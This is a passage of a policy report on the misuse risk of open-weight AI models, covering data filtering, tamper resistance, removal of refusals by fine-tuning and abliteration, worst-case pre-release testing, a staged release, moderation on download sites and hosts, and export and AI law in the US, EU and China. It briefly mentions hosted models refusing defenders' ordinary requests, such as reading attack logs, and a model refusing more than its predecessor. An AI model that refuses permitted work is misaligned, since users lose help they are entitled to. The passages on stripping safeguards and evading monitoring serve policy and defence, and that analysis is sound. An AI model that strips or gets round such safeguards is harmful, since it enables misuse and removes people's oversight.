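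O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter removes. The attack took 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models resisted for the whole attack, more than ten times longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining.

The attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect finding text to train on to be the bigger obstacle. The research collection they used was part of a project that cost its makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. But nobody has established how much such material an attacker would need.

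Filtering also fails when users supply the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the right summary. A model connected to a search engine might find the papers without the user's help. This adds less risk than it seems to, because a person who can find the right paper can also read it, though a beginner may need a model to explain it. A model that knows no virology may also be worse at searching for it, as a human beginner would be, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

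OpenAI had less success with a milder version. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, it reused an older filter for weapons-related material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not reduced in the same way. The two did about equally well in biology, perhaps because half of a very large amount of text is still enough to learn from.

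Filtering seems best suited to removing precise facts that appear in few documents. It works poorly against bad behaviour, such as producing abusive text, which a model can learn from almost anything. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this didn't help and often raised the filtered models' scores.

Hacking is an even harder case, because good programmers need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A model can also become better at hacking after pretraining. According to Z.ai's technical card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements come from later training. Its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Better filtering of the pretraining data would not have affected that later training, in which the model practised its skills.

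Filtering the training data therefore mainly hinders beginners who would rely on a model for biology they don't know. The drawbacks fall mostly on virologists and vaccine researchers, because the model lacks knowledge of their field, though they can give it the papers they are working from. Filtering doesn't restore any monitoring, since failed attempts at misuse are no easier to observe than successful ones.

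### Training a model to resist changes

Developers can also train a finished model in ways meant to make its safeguards hard to undo. In one method, circuit breaking, they train the model to scramble its internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up, but not otherwise. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking made up for the weakness of filtering, because models trained this way couldn't use dangerous text in the prompt. But it quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons, so a company that adapts such a model to its own documents could disable the safeguard without noticing. Combining fine-tuning on biology with text in the prompt defeated every defence the researchers tried.

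Methods for making models resist tampering have a poor record. Their inventors often report that a model withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best methods last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* states that attackers can reverse "unlearning", or training meant to erase particular knowledge, with fewer than 100 examples. Methods that last longer tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency, which makes it worse for every user.

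A defence from September 2026 is more promising, at least on its inventors' figures. Voss (2026), in *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks*, reports that Muhamed, Diab and Smith at Carnegie Mellon University edited the weights of finished models to protect their refusals. This cut the success rate of a standard attack on Meta's Llama 3 from 85% to 1.8%, and the rate stayed below 10% across six families of models. A stronger automated attack still succeeded 18% of the time, down from 88.7%. The defence also takes far fewer resources to set up than earlier ones, so makers have little excuse not to try it. But earlier methods fared poorly against outside teams, so the real protection is probably weaker than these figures.

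Making refusals harder to remove helps only if the model refuses in the first place. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks, so an attacker making those requests would have had no refusals to remove.

Removing refusals from the largest models is an uncertain process and can make them measurably worse, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point. This may put off some attackers who want a model for long, difficult tasks.

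Tamper resistance probably stops people who would give up after one or two attempts. Its value depends on how many others succeed, because any one of them can share the altered model with everyone else. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, makes this point. A safeguard that defeats 99 out of 100 attackers achieves little if the other one uploads a working copy, and the model's maker would not see any of the 100 attempts.

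### Testing the model as an attacker would

If people can remove a model's safeguards, its maker needs to know how dangerous the model is without them. Many safety tests of open-weight models measure how often the model refuses harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that such tests cover only the released version, which a determined attacker would not use.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version it could. It assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI removed the refusals, then trained the larger gpt-oss model further with its own best methods. It gave the model a web browser and expert question sets for biology, and 264 practice challenges for hacking. OpenAI did not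 release the resulting models.

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large, partly because the model no longer refused | Slight, and possibly due to chance |
| Compared with o3, a leading closed OpenAI model | Worse on all of OpenAI's own tests but one, about equal on outside tests | Worse on every test |
| Compared with other open-weight models | Slightly better in general | Not tested |
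| Main remaining weakness | Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Managing time and using tools over a long task |

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which for biology means that a model can give a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified gpt-oss was also below that level. OpenAI then released the weights.

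The comparison with other open-weight models was probably unfair to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same extra training, which could probably have made them more capable than the versions tested. The release may therefore have added even less danger than the results suggest. They acknowledge, however, that a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss with a larger training set or better software around the model.

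A bigger problem is that the software used with a model keeps improving after the weights are released. In 2025 the modified gpt-oss couldn't complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints, mostly because it wasted time and mishandled its tools. Attackers can now run the same weights in much better agent software, or train them on newer models' answers. A pre-release test can leave a margin for such improvements, but nobody knows how large that margin should be.

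Apart from gpt-oss, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model whose maker had reported such a test before release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting similar evaluations. They also object that OpenAI judged its own model by its own rules, and they want shared standards that become stricter as models become more capable. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release, but this doesn't mean the test failed, because OpenAI designed it on the assumption that they would.

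An assessment of a model's misuse risk depends heavily on the attacker it assumes. A model that is useless to a state laboratory might greatly help a student, so a test designed for one may miss the danger from the other. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that makers specify the assumed attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang also cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian parliament in February 2026 that current tests can reveal a danger but can't rule one out.

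Testing alone doesn't stop anyone from misusing a model. If the maker keeps the weights private after a bad result, neither attackers nor honest users can get them. If the result is good, the test only delays honest users' access. Either way, the maker can't learn from the test how people later use the weights.

### A two-week delay

In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety publicly as a reason for such a delay. For two weeks, only selected security partners could use the model's most sensitive abilities, under controlled conditions. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released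 the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

The card for GLM-5.3 says the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". But Axios reports that the company had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws, so the ability can't have been a complete surprise.

Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai added three protections: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The first two work only where a host runs them. The training came with the downloaded weights, but people who downloaded them could remove it. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model.

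Two weeks is much too short a time to repair the world's software. Z.ai said its GLM models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, more than 1,000 of them serious. Many of these projects depend on a few volunteers, who would need to write, test and distribute the fixes. Even the four-month head start that defenders got with Mythos may have been too short for slow organisations.

In a framework they published later, Z.ai and Concordia AI argue that makers should set stricter limits for releasing weights than for offering hosted access, because a host's safeguards can reduce some of the risk and a maker loses that protection once it releases the weights. The delay was consistent with this principle, but Z.ai announced its length in advance, so the tests had little chance of changing the outcome.

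The delay did very little harm to honest users. Small security teams outside the partner programme had to wait a fortnight, and Z.ai had justified releasing the weights by arguing that such teams should have tools as good as those of large companies. The added refusals may be a more lasting nuisance. In *More refusals than 5.2*, a post on the model's download page, an anonymous user praises GLM-5.3 but complains that it refuses more than its predecessor and in the same words as Claude. One complaint is weak evidence, but it suggests that the people who put up with the refusals are those who don't bother to remove them.

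During the two weeks, Z.ai could monitor how its partners used the model. Afterwards, it could monitor only people who used the model through its own service. The download page later showed 410,074 downloads in a month, though one person can download a model many times.

Some proposals would let a maker keep partial control for longer. Casper and colleagues describe split deployment, in which users run part of the model and the maker's server runs the rest. No one can produce a token without the server, so the maker could cut off a user. But constant network traffic slows the model, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small. A maker could also encrypt the weights before release so that only it can prepare prompts for them. Current techniques are practical for models with tens of millions of weights, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. For now, a maker that wants months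 of monitoring has to keep the whole model on its own servers.

### What download sites remove

Most people get open-weight models from a few big sites, so these sites can make harmful versions harder to find. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in the AI publication Transformer, reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as stripped of their safeguards in July, many of which remained in November. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives a figure of about 600 for 2024. Removing safeguards used to take time and expertise, but it has recently become much easier.

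Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals doesn't necessarily break this rule, because its creator may not have designed it for any of these purposes. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the result is just "an answering machine". Security defenders whose requests were refused by hosted models might agree.

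Hugging Face has enforced the policy unevenly. In early October 2026, it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader still offered another version without safeguards to users who accepted some conditions, and claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Models that other uploaders openly marketed for attacks also remained. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others. Its enforcement matters more because Nvidia, the world's leading AI chipmaker, will be responsible for these decisions once it buys the company.

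Part of the explanation, according to Casper and colleagues, is that download sites host so many models that they struggle to identify the ones that break their rules. Checking for missing refusals shouldn't be very expensive, though. If it cost $20 per model to ask a few dozen harmful questions and count the refusals, Hugging Face could check 6,500 models for $130,000. Judging what a model is for is harder, because the same model without refusals could serve a criminal or a company's security team. A rule against models marketed for attacks is easier to enforce, but uploaders can get around it by choosing a name that doesn't suggest attacks.

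People can also move a banned model to another site. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, where many people could find them again. The models were still there more than a week after that report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

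Removal still has some value. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can strip a model's safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from offering stripped models to everyone. A teenager who wants to harass a classmate is more likely to give up after a failed search than a ransomware gang is. Removing image models tuned to depict a particular person without consent also prevents almost no legitimate use. The case for removing general language models that lack refusals is weaker, because some defenders and researchers need them.

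A site could instead require people to log in and prove who they are before downloading such models. This would discourage some casual misusers and give investigators a list of names, but it would also create a record of everyone's downloads. That record would not show what anyone did with the model, or who received a copy from someone else.

Better ways of tracing models would help download sites find renamed copies of models they have already banned. Researchers can put a hidden mark in a model's weights, or compare two sets of weights to see whether one descends from the other. The UK AI Security Institute likens these methods to fingerprinting. People can evade them with some effort, and the main obstacle is getting download sites to adopt them.

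### Clouds and managed hosts

Many users run the largest open-weight models on other companies' machines. What a company can do about misuse depends on which service it sells.

| Service | What the company can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Uploaded models and the accounts that download them | Remove a model or restrict who gets it |
| Rented machines | Who pays, and how much computing they use | Check identities and end a contract |
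| Managed hosting | Every exchange, unless it has chosen not to look | Screen exchanges, close accounts and store records |

A cloud company could ask customers for identification before renting them enough chips to run a model like Kimi K3. That would mainly affect people who need the largest models but can't buy a server. A customer using a stolen identity or a front company might still get through. To examine what runs on the machines, the cloud company would have to look inside its customers' systems. Hospitals and banks rent machines partly because it doesn't do that. Heavy use alone is weak evidence of misuse, because a company serving a chatbot and a gang searching for software flaws may need the same number of chips.

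Managed hosts are the only companies outside the maker that can restore nearly all the monitoring a closed model has, though only for their own customers. They can use the same classifiers and keep the same 30-day records, but this causes the same loss of privacy for honest customers and the same false alarms. They often lack a reason to pay for this, because competitors offer the same model and strict screening raises a host's costs and annoys more of its customers.

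Some hosts compete by refusing fewer requests. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that runs models without safeguards for customers such as security testers. The company offers a moderation layer that customers can configure, and says it is working on preventing violence. When it launched in September 2026, it did not have robust identity checks. A service like this could be safer than local use if it kept records and investigated suspicious accounts, because criminals would risk discovery while defenders could still get answers. But if it doesn't know who its customers are, it can do little more than close an account, and the customer can open another.

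Screening by separate hosts is also weak because a banned customer can try the next one. Suppose ten hosts offer the same model, and each has an independent 50% chance of catching a particular misuser before any harm is done. The chance that all ten catch this person is only about 1 in 1,000. The hosts could improve those odds by telling each other which accounts they close. This would mean sharing information about people who might be innocent, and a false alarm at one host could lock a security researcher out of all ten.

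## How do laws treat open and closed models differently?

A company usually takes on more legal duties by hosting an AI model than by publishing its weights. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two closed models, one for nearly three weeks. In August the government reportedly left American open-weight models out of its new testing scheme. The European Union exempts most open models from some paperwork, though not the most powerful ones. China makes companies police the AI services they offer to the Chinese public but lets them publish weights worldwide.

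The difference is partly practical, because a government can order a company to shut down a service within hours, but an order to withdraw published weights would leave every downloaded copy working. The result fits poorly with the goal of safety, since many of these rules add to the burden on models whose misuse someone can already detect.

### The American decision to wait

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered a study of powerful models with public weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, collected 332 public comments and reported in July 2024. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence either to justify restricting such models or to rule out ever restricting them.

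The agency advised the government to measure the capability lag, define levels of risk in advance and be ready to restrict access if models reached those levels. Its definition of a risky model fit open-weight models well because it included any large model that someone could easily modify to make it dangerous, even if the maker had added safeguards.

NTIA also recognised that if the government waited for evidence to justify a restriction, that evidence might appear only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous ability. That would be too late if the weights were public.

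In January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list of goods and technology that need an export licence, but left out weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, so for the next year American export law had no specific entry for model weights, open or closed.

### The export directive of June 2026

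Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working at Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

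The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail, and the two sides later described it very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

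The legal basis was just as disputed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but it covered foreign nationals from every country.

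American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable users receive only answers, not the weights or code. The Commerce Department has previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access alone doesn't count as releasing a technology. The department could reply that distillation lets a foreign company extract a model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument would succeed, because people can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the country as an export.

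Rozenshtein considers the weights themselves a much better fit for export law, because they are the actual technology. But the export regulations exempt software that its maker has distributed widely. If Anthropic had put Fable's weights online on 9 June, it might therefore have had a better legal defence on 12 June than it did after keeping them on its own servers. The government also could not have switched the model off. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill would settle some of the legal doubt, but only for hosted access.

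The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the models went offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then, Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier and promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Axios said it was unclear what had changed to keep foreign nationals out, which had been the purpose of the order.

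*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in *Foreign Policy In Focus*, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. Anthropic's tests support this for the disputed method, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws and the order did not affect Kimi. The tests don't show that other models matched everything Mythos 5 could do. The government gained new safeguards and commitments from the episode, so it may not regard the reversal as a defeat.

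Lawfare reports that users around the world lost trust, and that the defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

### Voluntary tests for closed models

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out this kind of control. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Their developers can offer the government access for up to 30 days before giving a model to other trusted partners.

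The order states that this part of it does not authorise a compulsory licence for developing or publishing models. The Commerce Department based its letter to Anthropic on older export law, so the letter did not formally contradict the order, though companies could understandably see a contradiction.

The distinction between open and closed models comes from the testing framework that officials discussed with AI companies on 4 August, not from the order itself. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the government would ask for tests only of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. This would probably cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not be covered. Open-weight models from American companies such as Nvidia would be exempt.

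These details come from people familiar with the framework, because the government did not release the text. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the White House had no plans to release it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later confirmed that it was still unreleased. The exemption may be temporary, since Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that open-weight models might have to undergo review later if there were a breakthrough in their abilities.

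The tests are voluntary, but Ramkumar reports that executives think skipping them would be risky, particularly if a safety problem emerged later. The burden has also included restricting access, as when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers in late June at the government's request.

Exempting open models is backwards, because they are the models that gain little from testing after release. The exemption has probably done little harm so far, since American open-weight models have been well behind the best closed ones. It would matter much more if an American company released the weights of a model as capable as Mythos 5.

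Another part of the executive order treats open and closed models alike. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, whichever model they use, but cases against people who run models on their own computers will usually be harder to prove.

### Congress and the states

Transformer reported in December 2026 that members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models. None is yet law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals would affect open-weight and closed models differently, even where the same wording applies to both.

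Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If publishing weights counts as a release, the Act would require approval for open models, which the August framework doesn't. A refusal can only work before the weights are published. A power to block models already in use would give the government much more control over hosted models than over downloaded ones.

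The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could burden developers of open models more, because they can't supervise an agent that someone else has modified and deployed. A court would also have to decide how much of the blame that person bears.

Meanwhile, Congress is advancing a bill that would encourage people to adopt American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

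California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, have no exemption for open weights. Under California's law, making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deployment. Both laws require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A framework takes about as much work for an open model as for a closed one. The reporting requirement mainly affects companies that host models, because they are the ones likely to see an incident.

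In practice, the size limits in both laws exclude most open-weight models. The laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), and the strongest open-weight models probably took about a tenth of that. The laws' main duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### The European exemption and its limit

The European Union's AI Act exempts the maker of a general-purpose model from some duties if it publishes the weights, along with information about the model's design and use, under a free and open-source licence. DeepSeek's MIT licence should qualify. A maker that writes its own licence, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3, may lose the exemption if that licence restricts how people can use or share the model.

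The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities are great enough to cause serious harm across the EU.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of the training data and follow a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep technical documents for regulators and inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
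| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft | No | No | Yes |

For ordinary models, the law is slightly stricter on closed ones, but the extra duties are mostly paperwork and none involve screening users. Above the limit, the same rules apply to both, but they are harder for makers of open models to meet because they have to do nearly all the work of reducing risks before release.

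The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The maker must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. Epoch AI estimated that several leading open models of 2025 and early 2026 took 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about half the threshold. By that estimate, they kept the exemption unless the Commission decided otherwise.

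Kimi K3 is much closer. Training takes roughly six operations per token for every weight in use, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion weights for each token. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens. The same amount of text would give

6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is 3% short of the limit, which Kimi K3 would reach at about 16 trillion tokens of training text. The law also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. Kimi K3 is therefore probably over the limit, unless Moonshot trained it on less text than its predecessor. Kimi K3.1 Pro is even more likely to be over, because it had further training.

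Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, as distillation and the jump in hacking ability from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 show. Much of the danger may lie outside the model. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, quotes Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge computer scientist, who points to the "harness", the software that lets a model run code and act on its own. The Commission can label a model a systemic risk even below the computing limit, which helps with distilled models, but officials would first have to notice the danger.

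Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a maker to withdraw a model from the European market. For an open-weight model, such an order might stop businesses from offering it in Europe, but it wouldn't remove the copies people already have.

### China's two aims

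China's main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, applies to services for the public in mainland China. Providers must stop illegal output, act against users who break the law, keep records and report to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. The regulation does not cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the mainland public.

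Moonshot has to monitor a Chinese user of its chatbot, but has no duty to monitor someone in Brazil who downloads Kimi K3. Of all these legal systems, China's makes the sharpest division between monitored and unmonitored use. It is largely meant to control what people in China read and write, and it does little to limit hacking abroad.

People have speculated since the release of DeepSeek's R1 about whether Beijing will keep allowing open releases. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, and many people took this to mean that it would. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi went on to call for AI to be secure and controllable. Chinese leaders have paired development with security in this way for more than a decade. In August, Webster thought the government had not yet decided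 how to balance the two.

The case for a change is that Chinese models are becoming more dangerous. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, who expects that China "may make the same calculation as the US" as its models approach the level of Mythos. Hackers can use an open-weight Chinese model against Chinese companies as easily as against American ones.

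The opposing argument is that open models give China influence. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares these models to the telecoms equipment Huawei sold around the world. She says Chinese companies give the weights away, sell products around them and profit from the resulting dependence.

Policy in practice has stayed permissive, as the releases of GLM-5.3 in August and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November showed.

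### Why a national limit stops at the border

A country's laws are hard to enforce against people and companies that its courts and officials can't reach. The Commerce Department could shut down Fable 5 with a letter because Anthropic is an American company that runs the model itself. It has no comparable power over Moonshot, which trains its models in China and doesn't need American permission to publish them. The EU's law applies to foreign companies that put models on the European market, but a fine is hard to collect from a company with no offices or customers in Europe.

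Governments can still act against people on their own territory. The United States could forbid American sites from distributing a Chinese model, or American companies from using it. Honest businesses would mostly obey, but a criminal could download the files from a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on intangible goods such as software and data have been far less effective than controls on physical goods. In the 1990s, for example, the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and prosecutors dropped their investigation of him in 1996 without bringing charges.

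An ordinary computer could run PGP, but the largest AI models need servers full of advanced chips. Because those chips are physical goods, a government can stop some of them at a border.

### Controls where a government still has a grip

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but thinks export controls can still reduce the risks if governments apply them at the right "chokepoints", the few places that nearly everyone has to pass through.

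Chips are an obvious candidate for controls, and so are the cloud companies that rent them out. Such controls have an advantage over the June directive because they can hinder foreign developers and anonymous attackers as well as American companies with monitored services.

The best objection to export controls comes from a commentary in Just Security, which argues that they are unlikely to succeed when people all over the world share and adapt open models. It accepts that the controls impose real costs in areas such as chip-making equipment and may gain time. Chip controls also don't restrict models small enough to run on a gaming card. Still, if a chip shortage lengthened the capability lag, defenders would gain some time.

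### Keeping open models legal, or promoting them

On 24 July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups asked American policymakers to support open weights and avoid premature restrictions. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and OpenAI among the signatories. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers can't control models once they are published, and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

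Hosted models refused to read Hugging Face's attack logs that month, which supports the argument about defenders. So does the June directive, which cut off every customer of two models at once. The statement's weakness is the word "premature". If restrictions must wait for harm, they will come too late for the model that caused it, as NTIA recognized in 2024. The signatories would have a stronger case if they gave a test for when a restriction is no longer premature. Several of them also sell chips or computing to people who run open models.

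The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants the government to go further and bargain with AI companies for more open-weight models. The leading AI companies have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security and on preventing distillation. The institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that companies using this protection should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around American releases instead of building on Chinese models such as Qwen or DeepSeek. The proposal cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones.

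The independent evaluation would improve on the August framework, under which American open models reportedly face no review at all. But a release schedule puts pressure on the evaluators, because failing a model also means missing its release date. The proposal also depends on how capable the American models are, since few people will switch to models weaker than the Chinese ones, and stronger models would give criminals new capabilities. The added danger is smallest when the two are about equal, but even then nobody can monitor local use of the American model any better than local use of the Chinese one.

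Hedlin similarly wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Safer models would help the many users who use a model without modifying it and want it to resist manipulation. They would do much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because criminals can choose whichever available model is most useful to them.

### Withholding the most dangerous abilities

The remaining proposal is to stop companies from releasing models that are too dangerous. In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the government should be able to block a leading model if outside assessors find that it poses unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. When the directive arrived, Anthropic repeated that it supported such a power only if it was exercised through a transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein likewise thinks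 that Congress should create a proper framework if the government is going to switch models on and off.

A power like this would work best for open weights as a check before release. It would avoid the oddity of the August framework, because the same dangerous ability would trigger the same review whether the company planned to host the model or publish it. A regulator could then approve a model for hosted use but refuse permission to publish its weights, which would preserve both the model's benefits and the monitoring of misuse.

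American courts might object to a licensing system for releasing model weights. They have treated some computer code as speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and they are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish. Weights differ from code that programmers write and others read, because nobody can read a trillion numbers as an argument. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats it as an open question whether weights are protected speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. These might include short deadlines for officials and a quick appeal to a judge.

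Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. He also dislikes leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. He is right that restrictions are unlikely to block abilities that foreign open-weight models already have. But when only American companies have reached a new ability, withholding the weights can still delay misuse by some months, as the lag between Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro did.

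A longer delay would need China's agreement. AI safety was expected to come up when Xi visited Trump in Washington on 24 September. Both governments would benefit from keeping the best hacking tools away from criminals, but a limit on open releases would hurt China more, because its companies publish most of the leading open models. Each side could check the other's compliance fairly easily, since anyone can see whether a company has put its weights online, though it would be harder to tell whether a leak was an accident.
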